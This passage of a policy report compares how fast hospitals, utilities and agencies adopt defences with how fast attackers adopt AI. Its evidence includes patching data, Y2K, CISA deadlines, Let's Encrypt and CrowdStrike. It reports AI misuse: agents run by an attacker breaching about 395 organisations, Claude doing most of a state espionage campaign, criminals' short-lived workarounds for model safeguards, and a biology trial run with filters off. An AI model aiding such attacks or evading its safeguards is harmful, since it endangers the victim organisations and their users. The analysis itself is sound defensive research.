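Verizon suggests that the first-week figure, which has barely moved in four years, may be a "speed of light" for patching. Abbasi goes further, concluding that gradual investment in staff, tools or process can't close the gap and that software has to make repairs autonomously. Qualys sells products for this, and its data don't rule out other explanations. For example, organisations may patch only a third of cases in the first week because they have decided that the rest can wait.

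Slow defenders are also vulnerable to old flaws. Among listed flaws with recent signs of attack, attackers were using nearly half almost every day, and four fifths of these dated from before 2024. A water company two years behind on patches would still have blocked some of these attacks. In another part of Verizon's data, 26% of organisations still had flaws from 2021 that let an intruder gain extra privileges, and 11% had such flaws from 2018.

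These figures probably make infrastructure look better than it is. To appear in the data, an organisation must scan its computers for flaws, which already puts it ahead of a water company with no security staff. Operators are also reluctant to scan industrial controllers, because some older ones crash when they receive unexpected messages. The patching figures combine all industries, so they don't show how long a hospital or power company takes to patch.

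Verizon counts attacks by industry, but these counts are weak evidence of how well each industry defends itself. It recorded 638 incidents at utilities and did not know the victim's size in 90% of them. In 597 of the incidents, someone obtained data they should not have had, which Verizon counts as a breach. An attack that stopped a pump without exposing data would count as an incident but not as a breach, and attacks that failed or went unnoticed are not counted.

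### Why attackers left weak organisations alone

Many organisations are easy to attack, yet most of them get through the year without a disaster. Murphy and Stone explain this by looking at what attackers have to gain. They call an organisation "trailing-edge" if it has old software, few security staff and slow patching. A British government survey they cite suggests that such organisations are common: only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

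These organisations have been safer than their defences would suggest because attacking them was not worth the cost. Suppose an attack takes $10,000 of a skilled hacker's time and has a one in ten chance of producing a $50,000 ransom. The expected ransom is $5,000, less than the attack costs, so the hacker looks for a better target. A company in this position can neglect security for years, and each year without an attack makes the neglect seem justified. If AI cuts the cost of the attack to $500, the company and thousands of others like it become worth attacking, even though nothing about them has changed.

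Murphy and Stone identify three things that limited the number of attacks. People had to do much of the work, few had the skills, and many who did could earn a good living legally. Attackers also risked arrest, because investigators could recognise their habits and tools. AI weakens all three limits by doing more of the work, coaching beginners and leaving fewer personal traces. It can also shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and an attack, so an organisation that caught up with today's best practice might still be too slow.

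Garfinkel and Dafoe ask how the offence-defence balance changes when both sides invest more. But a trailing-edge organisation may not increase its investment until after an attack, and so may never reach the later stage in which defenders gain the advantage.

The argument is persuasive, but Murphy and Stone infer the protective effect of low interest mainly from the large number of weak organisations and the small number of known disasters. The argument also fits some infrastructure better than the rest. WannaCry hit the NHS although nobody had chosen it as a target, so being uninteresting offered no protection. Hospitals already attract criminals. Verizon recorded 1,438 healthcare breaches, and money was a motive in 99% of those with a known motive. At utilities, espionage was a motive in 71%, and a foreign government can find an attack worthwhile without a ransom. The organisations with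 the most of this protection to lose are probably small ones that neither criminals nor governments have bothered with so far, such as a rural town's water supplier.

Murphy and Stone give two reasons why it could be too late for such an organisation to improve once attacks begin. If many organisations are attacked in the same year, they will all try to hire from the same small pool of specialists. The work also takes years, as the American credit agency Equifax found. Auditors had told Equifax to automate its patching and keep an accurate list of its software, but it had not finished when a critical flaw became public in March 2017. Within days, staff patched the systems they knew about, but they missed one old web application. Attackers got in through it in May and took records on about 148 million people. Equifax was a large company with a security department, so a lack of money alone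 does not explain the delay.

Murphy and Stone accept that AI could help here. A tool that continuously listed every machine and its software would probably have found the forgotten application. AI can also monitor a network for unusual behaviour, and suppliers who use it to write safer software will protect their customers indirectly. But every organisation has a different collection of machines, so somebody has to fit an inventory or monitoring tool to each one. Murphy and Stone expect this to take many trailing-edge organisations months or longer.

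### Are operators using AI for security yet?

Evidence on how many hospitals and utilities use AI for defence is much weaker than the evidence on patching. An organisation that answers "we use AI for security" could be running a small trial, using AI routinely across the organisation, or just using an email filter with machine learning, as many filters have had for years.

Figures on general AI use are easier to find, but they are a poor substitute for figures on the uptake of defences. According to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), 45% of employees regularly used AI on their work devices in 2025, up from 15% a year earlier. The figure covers all industries and purposes. Two thirds of those using AI services did so through accounts their employer did not provide. Such accounts give a hospital's security team another source of leaks to watch, because staff can adopt AI much faster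 than the organisation can decide how to control it.

Hospitals take up some kinds of AI quickly. In a national survey for 2024, 71% of US hospitals reported using predictive AI built into their electronic health records, up from 66% in 2023. They use it for tasks such as identifying patients likely to deteriorate, so the figure does not measure the uptake of security tools. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to have it. Most hospitals using these tools got them from the company that supplied their records system, which had already done much of the work of integrating them. This supports Toner's suggestion to build AI defences into products that customers already have.

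## When have institutions absorbed a defence quickly?

Electronic records, which now bring AI into American hospitals, spread much faster there than in England. The share of US hospitals with at least a basic system rose from about 9% in 2008 to more than 80% by 2015. In several other cases, people and organisations also adopted a new technology or repaired old software much faster than the record of federal agencies and water companies would suggest.

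| Case | Period | Change | Known cost | Likely reason for the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 repairs in the US | About 1995 to 1999 | Nearly all critical federal systems ready in time | About $100 billion for the whole country | A date nobody could postpone |
| Electronic records in US hospitals | 2008 to 2015 | From about 9% of hospitals to more than 80% | $21 billion paid to hospitals | Payments for use, then penalties |
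| Federal repair of flaws under attack | November 2021 to 2023 | 72% fall in the share exposed for 45 days or more | Paid from agencies' own budgets | Binding deadlines and central monitoring |
| Encrypted web traffic | December 2015 to about 2020 | From 39% of page loads to 84% | About $3 million a year for the main free supplier | Free automatic certificates and browser warnings |
| Updates to the Chrome browser | 21 days in 2009 | 97% of active users on the new version | Almost nothing for the user | Automatic installation |

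These cases are as exceptional as the troubled federal programmes described earlier, so they show what is possible rather than what usually happens.

### Paying hospitals to change

In 2009 Congress passed the HITECH Act, which paid hospitals to use electronic records. To be paid, a hospital had to show it was using an approved system for particular tasks, such as ordering drugs. Unlike the smart-card targets, the Act rewarded use. Payments began in 2011, and from 2015 the government cut Medicare payments to hospitals that had not complied. According to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*, acute care hospitals received $21 billion, or roughly $4–5 million each.

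Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha tested whether the payments increased adoption by comparing 4,268 eligible hospitals with 851 ineligible ones. The University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) reports that adoption among eligible hospitals grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments and 14.2 afterwards, while among ineligible hospitals it grew by 0.1 points a year and then 3.3. Annual growth therefore rose by 11 points in the first group and 3.2 in the second, and the researchers credit HITECH with the difference of about 8 points a year, as AJMC reports.

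This calculation assumes that both groups would have sped up equally without the money. But ineligible hospitals had barely started adopting, and when adoption follows an S-curve, it speeds up most among organisations approaching the steep part. The 8-point estimate may therefore be too high, but it seems very unlikely that growth at eligible hospitals would have more than quadrupled without the payments.

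Hospitals got less from the records than Congress had hoped. In a federal survey for 2015, only about a quarter of hospitals could find, send and receive patients' records electronically and integrate records from elsewhere into their own systems. Many doctors complained about the time they spent typing. Adler-Milstein expected the investment to look worthwhile in a decade, but conceded to Medical Xpress (2017) that it might not feel like "money well spent right now". Jha, quoted in Fierce Healthcare, said the hard part would be using the records to improve care. The subsidy closed much of the gap between buying a system and switching it on, but hospitals still had to reorganise their work to benefit from the records.

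Even this success was slow compared with a head start of, say, nine months. Adoption rose from 9% to just over 80% in seven years. If we fit an exponential curve to that change, the share of hospitals without the defence took a little over three years to halve. At that rate, more than 80% of the hospitals that began without a defence would still lack it after nine months.

### A deadline nobody could move

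Many older programs stored years as two digits. On 1 January 2000 they would have read "00" as 1900 and miscalculated ages, interest payments and due dates. American organisations made most of the repairs between about 1995 and 1999. *Y2K Aftermath* (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, 2000) cites an estimate that the work cost government and business $100 billion in total, including more than $8 billion of federal spending.

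Much of the work was done late. In *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, published ten months before the deadline, the same committee warned that national emergency planning was just beginning and that company boards wrongly saw the problem as purely technical. It also noted that costs were rising, with AT&T's estimate tripling to $900 million. Yet the government counted 92% of critical federal systems as ready by the end of March 1999 and 99.9% by mid-December.

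Many teams saved time by using "windowing", in which the program assigns a century to each two-digit year, instead of rewriting every date with a four-digit year. With a cut-off of 30, it reads 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029, and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. This postpones the problem until dates reach the cut-off. Organisations also saved time by leaving less important systems until later.

Some of the agencies that met the Y2K deadline later missed the ones for smart cards and IPv6, probably because managers faced different consequences for doing nothing. Delaying IPv6 avoided the risk of an outage, but a manager who delayed the Y2K repair could expect one on a day when the whole country was watching. Congress helped with the repair by providing $3.35 billion in emergency funds and limiting the legal liability of companies that shared information about their readiness in good faith. Late starters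 could then copy the tools and methods of those who had gone first.

People still dispute whether the country needed to spend so much. Computers caused hundreds of minor problems, including late Medicare payments and a degraded spy satellite system, but no serious disruption. The quiet New Year persuaded many commentators that the public had been duped, as Slate recounts. Their best evidence is that countries such as Italy and Russia, which most analysts thought had spent less per head, also had few failures. The fear about chips embedded in equipment was certainly exaggerated. Forecasters had expected 2–3% of these chips to fail, but testing in late 1999 pointed to 0.001%.

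The Senate committee judged the spending necessary. It argued that other countries depended less on computers, had done more last-minute work than outsiders realised, and had sometimes switched to manual operation or turned their clocks back. Its chairman, Robert Bennett, told the Senate that people abroad had hidden failures out of embarrassment, according to Deseret News. These explanations are plausible, but the committee had spent two years urging everyone to prepare, so it was hardly neutral. The spending probably prevented some failures, but part of it went on dangers that barely existed.

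Either way, the repairs show that large institutions can find and change old code throughout their systems by a fixed date. However, they had several years' notice, knew exactly what kind of flaw to look for, and faced no attacker searching for the systems they had missed. Defenders against AI-assisted attacks do not know when their head start will end, so a government that wants the same urgency has to set its own deadline.

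### Deadlines for flaws under attack

In November 2021, CISA began publishing a list of flaws under attack and ordered civilian federal agencies to fix them. The order, *BOD 22-01*, normally allowed two weeks for recent flaws and six months for those identified before 2021. CISA granted no waivers, and an agency that couldn't fix a machine in time had to remove it from the network. Agencies also had to report their progress, increasingly through automatic feeds, so CISA could see who was behind, information the NHS lacked before WannaCry.

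*KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* (Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, 2023) gave CISA's first results. The share of listed flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72% at the federal agencies under orders, and by 31% among state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used CISA's scanning service but did not have to meet the deadlines. The list itself, or a general improvement in security, may therefore explain part of the federal gain. If agencies would have improved by 31% anyway, the order reduced their share of long-exposed flaws from 69% of the original level to 28%. But agencies also had better monitoring than many local governments, which may explain some of that further drop.

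An outside measurement supports a smaller effect. Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security, scans the internet for vulnerable machines. Its report *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) found that federal agencies fixed 63% more listed flaws by the deadline than other organisations did, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 54% in time and everyone else 34%. Government bodies as a whole, including state and local ones, were among the slowest to fix flaws, so federal agencies were not faster simply because they were public.

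Listed flaws also disappeared faster than others across all organisations, with a median of 174 days against 621. Much of the difference arose because listed flaws tend to be more severe. Being on the list made almost no difference for flaws of medium severity, but critical flaws disappeared 2.6 times faster if CISA had listed them. The median of 174 days is far longer than Verizon's recent median of 43, probably in part because Bitsight's scans include organisations that do not scan their own machines.

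The order did not penalise agencies for missing a deadline, as SecurityWeek notes, and nearly half of the most urgent federal repairs in Bitsight's data were late. Agencies still did clearly better than organisations the order did not bind, but their record would not be enough to protect a network in which one exposed machine lets an intruder reach the rest.

CISA has since tightened the deadlines, partly because of AI. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that since June 2026 agencies have had three days to deal with the most dangerous flaws, two weeks for many others and up to two months for the least serious. Agencies can fix the vulnerable system, disable it or take it off the internet. CISA (2026) judges urgency by whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether the machine is exposed to the internet, whether an attack can be automated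 and how much control it would give the intruder. Agencies must sometimes also check for break-ins that happened before they installed the patch.

In *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on a Tuesday in October that the agency had given civilian departments only until that Thursday to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. In Edwards's data, shorter deadlines generally went with faster repairs, but the median repair nearly always took much longer than the deadline. Many agencies will therefore probably miss three-day deadlines unless they get better at switching systems off. Letting them defer less dangerous flaws should help by freeing staff for the urgent ones.

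### Encryption that renews itself

HTTPS encrypts a website's traffic so someone on the same network cannot read or alter it. To use it, a site needs a certificate, a file in which an authority trusted by browsers confirms that the site controls its domain name. HTTPS dates from the mid-1990s, but only 39% of page loads used it in December 2015, according to the Linux Foundation's *Let's Encrypt*.

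That month a new charity-run authority, Let's Encrypt, opened to the public. According to *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019), the five largest existing authorities charged an average of $178 for a basic one-year certificate in 2015. Previously, administrators had to create a secret key, prove they controlled the domain and install the certificate, which often took more than an hour. They had to repeat this every year or so, and about a fifth of certificates lapsed before anyone renewed them.

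Let's Encrypt issues certificates for free and automates the process. A program on the web server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt replies with a random number. The program puts the number at an agreed address on the site, and Let's Encrypt issues the certificate after checking that the number is there. Each certificate lasts only 90 days, which discourages people from renewing by hand. Web hosting companies built the process into their services, so one company's decision could protect thousands of sites without their owners needing to know about certificates.

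Four years later, between 72% and 95% of page loads in Google's Chrome browser were encrypted, about twice the earlier share. The organisation had 13 full-time staff and spent about $3 million in 2018, according to Aas and colleagues. The spending figure excludes donated services and the time hosting companies and browser makers spent on their part of the work, so the total cost was higher.

The free certificates cannot explain the whole change. More than a third of the million most popular sites used them by 2019, but Let's Encrypt ranked only fourth among certificate authorities by number of encrypted connections in a test version of Firefox. Large sites, which account for much of the traffic, could always afford certificates. Chrome gave sites another reason to switch in January 2017, when it began to label unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card details "Not secure". In July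 2018 it extended the label to every unencrypted page. But encryption was already spreading before the warnings, and accounted for 45.5% of Firefox page loads in August 2016, according to Linux.com's *Let's Encrypt*.

Automation seems to have mattered at least as much as price. Another authority, StartCom, had been giving away certificates for non-commercial sites since 2011, but its customers had to do much more by hand, and most of the web remained unencrypted. The comparison is imperfect because StartCom charged for cancelling a certificate.

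Let's Encrypt took more than three years to prepare. Browsers and phones accept certificates only from authorities on a built-in list, and a new entry could take years to reach most Android phones. That wait would have been the slowest step, and improving the software could not have shortened it. The founders avoided it by persuading an established authority to vouch for their certificates.

### Updates without a decision

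Website owners or their hosting companies still had to decide to turn encryption on, but automatic updates require no such decision from most users. Chrome, which Google launched in 2008, downloads updates in the background and applies them when the user restarts the browser. In 2009 Thomas Duebendorfer, who worked at Google, and Stefan Frei used records from Google's web servers to compare the update systems of four browsers. Within 21 days of a new version's release, 97% of Chrome's active users had it. The figure was 85% for Firefox, 53% for Apple's Safari and 24% for Opera, whose users had to download and install each new version themselves.

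If the decline was exponential, Chrome's result implies a half-life of about four days and Opera's implies about 53 days. Opera was a minority browser that people had to seek out, so its users were probably not much less interested in software than Chrome's. The difference in how the browsers installed updates better explains the gap. By the same measure, the unencrypted share of web traffic had a half-life of about two and a half years, even with free certificates available.

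Automatic updates are less reliable on phones because people other than the user may also have to act. Apple makes both the iPhone and its software, so it can send a new version to every supported model at once. Google writes Android, but for many updates each phone manufacturer has had to adapt the software to its own models, and some network operators have wanted to test it as well. Older phones eventually stop getting updates. Google has responded by moving more of Android into parts it can update directly, so fewer companies have to agree.

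### Raising capacity or needing less of it

The hospital subsidies, the date repairs and the federal deadlines all made institutions more capable. Hospitals trained staff on new systems. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, many organisations preparing for 2000 found that their equipment lists were wrong or missing, and some documented their systems for the first time. Let's Encrypt and automatic updates instead reduced what users needed to know, much as the simplified tool in Cohen and Levinthal's equation let the firm with little expertise benefit almost as much as its stronger rival.

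Capacity is useful against many kinds of threat. A hospital with an accurate inventory and a practised way of taking machines offline can use both against a flaw that nobody has thought of yet. But the hospital has to keep paying to maintain that capacity. The inventories that organisations made for the year 2000 computer problem evidently did not all survive, since agencies preparing to replace their encryption have had to start by finding out where they use it.

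A defence that needs little capacity to adopt can reach a rural clinic as quickly as a bank, but someone still has to do the difficult work. For Let's Encrypt, a small specialist staff and a few companies that make browsers or host websites did most of it. A few buyers can also speed up a defence, as governments did when they ordered Covid vaccines before trials had finished. Such centralisation works best when the same product suits everyone. A browser is nearly identical on millions of computers, but two water companies may have different pumps, controllers and suppliers, so no central team can write one update for both.

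The two approaches can support each other. CISA's deadlines make agencies better at repairing flaws, but Goldstein and colleagues call the list "a clear example of the security burden falling on the customer". They want manufacturers to remove whole classes of flaws before selling a product, for instance by using programming languages that prevent common memory errors. This would reduce every later owner's work, although it would do little for a scanner a hospital bought ten years ago.

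### What a bad update can do

Many organisations turn automatic updates off because a faulty update can crash their computers, as happened on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells software called Falcon that monitors computers for signs of an intruder. Falcon runs in the kernel, the innermost part of Windows, where a fault can stop the whole machine. At 04:09 UTC that day, the company sent out a small file to help Falcon recognise new attack techniques. The file referred to 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing input from memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed.

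CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. A disproportionate share belonged to large organisations. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and many GP practices in England lost access to patients' records. Parametrix, an insurance analytics company, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

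Recovery was much slower than the spread. Falcon starts when Windows does, so many machines crashed every time they restarted and could not receive a fix over the network. Staff had to start them in a special mode and delete the file, often after typing in a long recovery key for the encrypted disk. Nearly all affected computers were back online after about ten days.

Some customers had set Falcon to run an older version until others had tested the new one. They still received the faulty file, because the setting applied to the program and not to the files describing new attacks. CrowdStrike had sent these files to everyone at once to protect customers quickly. A trial on a few thousand computers would probably have revealed the fault within minutes, since it crashed machines almost immediately. CrowdStrike has since begun to release the files in stages and to let customers choose when they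 receive them.

An individual operator deciding whether to test an update before installing it has to weigh the risk of a bad update against the risk of waiting. Suppose one update in 2,000 would stop a hospital's computers at a cost of $2 million, and a day of testing would catch it. Testing then saves an average of $1,000 per update. If the delay adds a one in 20,000 chance of a $10 million attack, it costs $500 on average, so the hospital should test. If AI makes such an attack four times as likely, the delay costs $2,000 on average, and the hospital should install the update immediately.

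In *After Cheap Discovery*, Sistany (2026) counts the risk that a fix will break something else among the burdens of repair, along with adapting the fix to older versions and waiting for customers to upgrade. He argues that AI that writes patches does not remove these burdens, although he knows of no published breakdown that would settle how large they are. He recommends more research on predicting which patches will cause trouble. CISA will take a flaw off its compulsory list if the supplier's patch does more harm than the flaw itself.

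Releasing updates in stages works well for faults that appear on ordinary computers, but less well for a fault that appears only when the update interacts with a 12-year-old scanner and a program that one hospital wrote for itself. The supplier doesn't have that combination to test, so the hospital still needs someone who can test the update on its own systems.

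## Do attackers absorb new tools faster than defenders?

A hospital has good reason to test an update before installing it, but an attacker whose tool fails has usually lost only some time and can try the next victim. Attackers also have no procurement rules, so a criminal can download an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) without asking a lawyer or waiting for next year's budget. Many criminal groups are too young to have an established elite that a new tool might threaten, which should make adoption easier if Horowitz's theory of military innovation is right.

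Attackers' freedom to choose their targets may matter even more. A defence that worked in only 3% of hospitals would be almost worthless to a health service, but an attack that works on 3% of 10,000 organisations gives a criminal 300 victims.

Attackers would have an advantage even if they were no better than hospitals at absorbing tools. Suppose 100 criminal groups and 100 hospitals start adopting AI on the same day, both with a half-life of 12 months. After one month, about six groups and six hospitals are using it, and the six groups can attack the other 94 hospitals. How much harm they can do depends on how many victims each group can handle. In the condition D < H + A, A is the time the quickest capable attackers need, while D has to cover slow defenders too.

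### Drones and germs

The Islamic State, for example, adopted drones quickly. According to Rassler's *The Islamic State and Drones* (2018), the group first killed with a drone carrying explosives in October 2016, when two Kurdish soldiers died. By the following spring it was carrying out 60 to more than 100 drone bombings a month in Iraq and Syria. The head of US special operations forces recalled a day with 70 drones in the air, when "our only available response was small arms fire". Governments were spending millions of dollars on countermeasures at the time.

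Rassler thinks the group had been planning the campaign for at least a year, although it looked sudden. The group bought parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries and organised production centrally. The Combating Terrorism Center's *CTC Perspectives Examines New Documents on Islamic State Drone Program* describes 21 internal documents, recovered in Mosul, that show how the group managed the work. The group also needed territory. RANE's *Beyond the Buzz* (2017) noted that it had long struggled to carry out attacks abroad and might not be able to repeat its drone attacks there. By September 2017, reported sightings of its drones had fallen to seven in a month. Countermeasures may explain only part of this decline, because the group was losing power in every other way too.

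The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had millions of dollars and trained scientists, but its biological weapons failed. It had more success with chemical weapons, and in 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study led by the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, drew on interviews with and letters from former leaders of the cult.

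The study's summary, which Wittes (2011) reproduces in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, attributes much of the trouble to the cult's organisation. The leaders did most of the work themselves to keep it secret, which limited their access to other people's skills. A strict hierarchy made it easy to start and fund the programmes, but gave control to people with poor judgement. The police were remarkably lax, yet even their occasional or expected actions badly disrupted the work.

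The head of Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and done doctoral work in virology, but Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, notes that he lacked practical knowledge of the bacteria the cult was trying to use. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig said a trained person can follow a recipe for a chemical weapon, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". This fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument that prior knowledge helps only when it is close enough to the new problem. Bleek thinks that if the cult had solved one problem, several others would still have stopped it. The cult's leader concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

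Aum was too odd to support firm generalisations. It was also persistent, and Danzig and his colleagues warn that a terrorist group's failures may be a sign that it will eventually succeed.

The Islamic State could buy working drones, so it had much less to learn than Aum did. Attackers, like hospitals, seem to adopt a tool quickly when the manufacturer has already done the difficult part. How fast they absorb AI should therefore depend on how much skill it still takes to use, which differs greatly between hacking and biology.

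### From disclosure to attack

Hackers have become much faster at exploiting newly disclosed vulnerabilities. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, writes that the time between the disclosure of a vulnerability and the first confirmed attack using it has fallen from ten months to three hours in five years, and that organisations take 243 days on average to patch. The three-hour and 243-day figures are not directly comparable, because the first records the earliest attack anywhere and the second is an average over many organisations. The three-hour figure also leaves out the great majority of vulnerabilities, which nobody attacks. A typical hospital will not face an attack within three hours of every disclosure, but it can no longer assume that it has weeks to patch.

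Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* reports that one attacker took nine hours to build a working exploit for a critical flaw and aim it at government bodies. The researcher whose team observed this said it was "faster than most patch approval processes even convene".

Defenders may also lose time before disclosure. Maintainers usually keep a flaw secret while they prepare a patch, which gives them a small head start. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents could find a flaw before the patch was public, when he knew only roughly what it was about. If attackers can do the same, they can find a flaw from a rumour, and maintainers lose their head start.

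The broadest recent figures come from Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). The Record's *Google* (Greig, 2026) reports that vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers had exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed in those eight months, compared with 127 for all of 2025, a monthly rate about two thirds higher. Google's researchers attribute the increase mainly to faster use of dangerous flaws that were already public, rather than to a surge in attacks on unknown ones. This puts organisations that patch slowly at greater risk, but it also means that faster patching could prevent many of these attacks.

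The flaws AI finds seem to be more dangerous. According to SecurityWeek's *Google* (Kovacs, 2026), they are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely. Yet attackers have exploited few of the flaws found by Anthropic, whose Project Glasswing has used AI to search for them since April 2026. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) identified 442 catalogued flaws credited to the company, of which attackers had exploited two (0.45%) by November.

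VulnCheck, a security company, treats this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But attackers ignore nearly all flaws, whoever finds them. Google's data include more than 25,000 flaws disclosed in January, July and August alone, so the 141 exploited flaws are less than 0.6% of all those disclosed over the eight months. The comparison is rough because VulnCheck and Google keep separate records of exploitation, but it gives no reason to think the flaws Anthropic found are unusually safe.

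The share of flaws exploited is also a poor guide to harm, because a single flaw can expose thousands of organisations. GreyNoise's *AI-Orchestrated Campaign Against PaperCut NG/MF* describes a campaign that used only two flaws in a program that manages office printing. The attacker, probably a Russian speaker, directed hundreds of AI agents running on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for open-weight models.

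| Time in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | The software's supplier publishes a security warning |
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker starts work |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in at a real organisation |
| 31 August, 21:00 | Full control of that organisation's network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | Mass campaign begins, with 11 organisations breached in 26 seconds |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in, bringing the total to at least 395 organisations in 48 countries |

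A patched version of the software was available before the attacker started. Schools that installed it within three days were safe, but those that took a week were probably too late. Verizon's patching data suggest that few organisations patch that quickly.

The attacker was also slow in some ways. About four days passed between the warning and the first break-in, and the attacker worked on the problem for only the last four hours. An attacker who started on 27 August could have broken into even the organisations that patched within a day or two.

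The attacker gained full control of only 12 organisations, about 3% of the victims. This took between five and 144 minutes, but the attacker did not follow up every break-in promptly. With AI, it had apparently gained more victims than it could deal with, much as a security team using AI can find more flaws than it can fix. The attacker had told the agents to avoid 28 countries, but 20 of the 440 systems they broke into were in those countries. Ordinary defences still helped, and a web firewall stopped at least one attack.

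GreyNoise does not know whether the attacker meant to steal data, demand ransoms or sell the access, so the eventual harm is unclear.

### How much skill criminals still need

This attacker had prior experience. GreyNoise had been tracking one of the campaign's servers since early July because of attacks on other companies' products, and the list of countries to avoid came from earlier campaigns.

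Research on criminal forums also suggests that AI mostly helps people who already have skills. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels. Up to January 2026, experienced programmers were using AI to save time on ordinary coding. People who ran high-volume schemes, such as spam websites, fake social media accounts and romance scams, used it to produce more material.

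Beginners gained little from AI because they often could not tell which part of its code was wrong, and they could already get ready-made attack scripts that were easier to use. Safeguards in commercial models also hindered them, since workarounds usually stopped working within about a week. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone on the forums using AI to discover a new vulnerability.

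Hughes and colleagues also question how freely criminals can experiment. Criminals have no outside investors to pay for failures, have few reliable ways to share what they learn, and must worry about both the police and their rivals. As a result, the researchers argue, new methods take a long time to mature and most experiments fail before they spread.

Forum members took up AI coding on a large scale from January 2026, as improved versions of Anthropic's Claude spread through the software industry. Newcomers still complained that they could not get anything useful out of it, and some people who finished a project could not make money from it. The study covers low-level crime, and anyone with an effective method has good reason not to post about it, so it is weak evidence about professional gangs. It also did not set out to study governments.

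More ambitious attackers have had mixed results. In May 2026, Google reported the first case in which it believed criminals had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but their own errors probably interfered, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In an earlier espionage campaign, which Anthropic attributed to the Chinese government, Claude did 80–90% of the work. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reports that only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

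### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on biology is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks modelled on the production of a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models with some safety filters off. Four of the 77 with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

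That difference is far too small to mean anything, but the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Because so few people in either group succeeded, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed. The AI group got further on average, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. When the researchers pooled results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

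Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that people learn some laboratory skills best by watching. The models also often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and novices find it hard to notice such mistakes. Beginners on the criminal forums had the same difficulty with code.

Models have improved greatly since the trial, which began in June 2025 with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 arrived only two weeks before the trial ended. The clearest change is in computing. Healey cites a test in which Anthropic's later model, Mythos Preview, turned known flaws into eight working exploits within hours, for well under $20,000. In biology, Hong and colleagues point to newer specialised systems that make significantly fewer errors on some tasks where the trial's models did badly. People are also getting better at using AI, whereas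 40% of the trial's AI group never uploaded a picture for the models to examine. A novice today would therefore probably gain more than the trial's participants did, though better advice does not by itself provide manual skill or a laboratory. The trial provided the laboratory, and did not test whether participants could have obtained materials or kept their work secret.

### Who gains first

Experienced criminals who will attack any exposed organisation and fraudsters who make money from volume have been the first to benefit from new tools. Both groups can tolerate a high failure rate and already know how to turn access or attention into money. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) describes a wider shift towards autonomous attacks, although the page also promotes Google's own AI defences.

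Governments can adopt AI quickly as well. Groups backed by China, North Korea and Russia already use it to research vulnerabilities, according to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*. But Healey expects AI to help less with the most difficult espionage. A spy has to get into a particular, well-defended network and stay hidden there for months, and cannot switch to an easier target. A government that wants to cause widespread disruption does not face these constraints, and would gain in the same way as the criminals.

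Beginner hackers will adopt AI later than skilled ones, but perhaps not much later. Since the 2000s, skilled criminals have sold attacks as a service to customers who lacked the skill to carry them out. Hughes and colleagues imagine a "crime-gang-in-a-box" that does the same with AI. They treat this as hypothetical and found almost no discussion on the forums of using AI agents to run criminal businesses. If somebody builds one that works, its customers will need little expertise, just as defenders need little to receive automatic browser updates.

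Terrorists who want biological weapons will probably be among the last to benefit from new tools, because they still have to do difficult physical work in secret. This is only slightly reassuring, since one success could do more harm than thousands of ordinary break-ins.

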